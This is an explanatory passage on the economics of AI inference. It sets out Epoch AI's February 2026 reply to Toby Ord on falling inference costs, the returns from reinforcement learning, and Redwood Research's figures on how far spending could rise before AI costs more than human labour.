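In a February 2026 reply to Ord's later work, Epoch AI accepts that inference can be costly at first but disputes that it stays costly. Its example is an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same work costs $500 after two years. If they fall fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch's estimate, it costs $2,000. Ord examined the cost of running models on METR's tasks only for models that were the best available when they came out, so his figures don't show how cheaply later models can do the same tasks.

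Epoch AI also thinks Ord underestimates the possible gains. His estimates of the returns from inference mostly concern longer reasoning and leave out best-of-n and similar methods. His estimate for reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI's early reasoning models, which used so little compute for it that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. In one later study, a newer reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one on comparable benchmarks, though the study used far less compute than OpenAI did for o1 or o3.

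Epoch AI acknowledges that prices may not keep falling this quickly. Small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar work, and benchmarks may not show this. Models below a certain size probably can't work well as general agents, however good their training.

Lower prices support forecasts of wider use more strongly than forecasts of new records. If an AI can do a job today at ten times the cost of a person, and its cost falls fivefold each year, it will match the person's cost in about 17 months even if the best models don't improve. A new record may need a better model or more inference than anyone has used before. If developers stop raising their spending per question, the amount of inference per question can grow only as fast as computation gets cheaper. In the worked example, that reduces inference's contribution over two years from 9 points to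 2.4.

Redwood Research's figures suggest that users spending 3% of the human cost on a task could spend about 33 times as much before AI became more expensive than a person. Spending would reach that level in a little over three years if it tripled annually, and in 15 months if it grew 18-fold a year. Lower prices would let users buy more compute for the same money but wouldn't change the spending limit. Users might pay more than the human cost for speed or for results that people can't produce, such as a proof of an unsolved problem. AI could therefore keep setting records in research mathematics by using more inference after spending on ordinary office work had reached its limit.
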